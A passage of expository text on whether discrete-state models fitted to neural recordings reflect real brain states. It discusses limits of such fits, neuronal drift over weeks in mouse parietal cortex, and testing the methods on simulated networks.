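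A fitted state is therefore a summary of recorded activity that predicts well at a chosen time interval. It may correspond to a stable pattern in the brain, but the fit alone doesn't establish this. The networks of Torre and colleagues, for instance, imitated a two-state model without having a separate attractor for each state. The fit also doesn't show that the states meet the Nerode criterion. An experimenter can test only a few stimuli, and unrecorded neurons may differ between two moments that the model assigns to the same state.

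Longer recordings would help if the network stayed the same. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in mice for a month while they performed a familiar navigation task. The relation between a neuron's activity and the task was mostly stable within a day but changed greatly over weeks, although the mice kept performing well. A table built from a month of data would therefore combine transitions from several different systems, but a single day of data may contain too few examples of rare transitions.

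Nobody can restart a living brain from the same state and change a single variable, so these methods are easier to test on simulations. Researchers could simulate a network whose states they know, hide most of its units and check whether a discrete-state model recovers the states. Success would show that the method can work under those conditions, though a brain may have no discrete states to recover.
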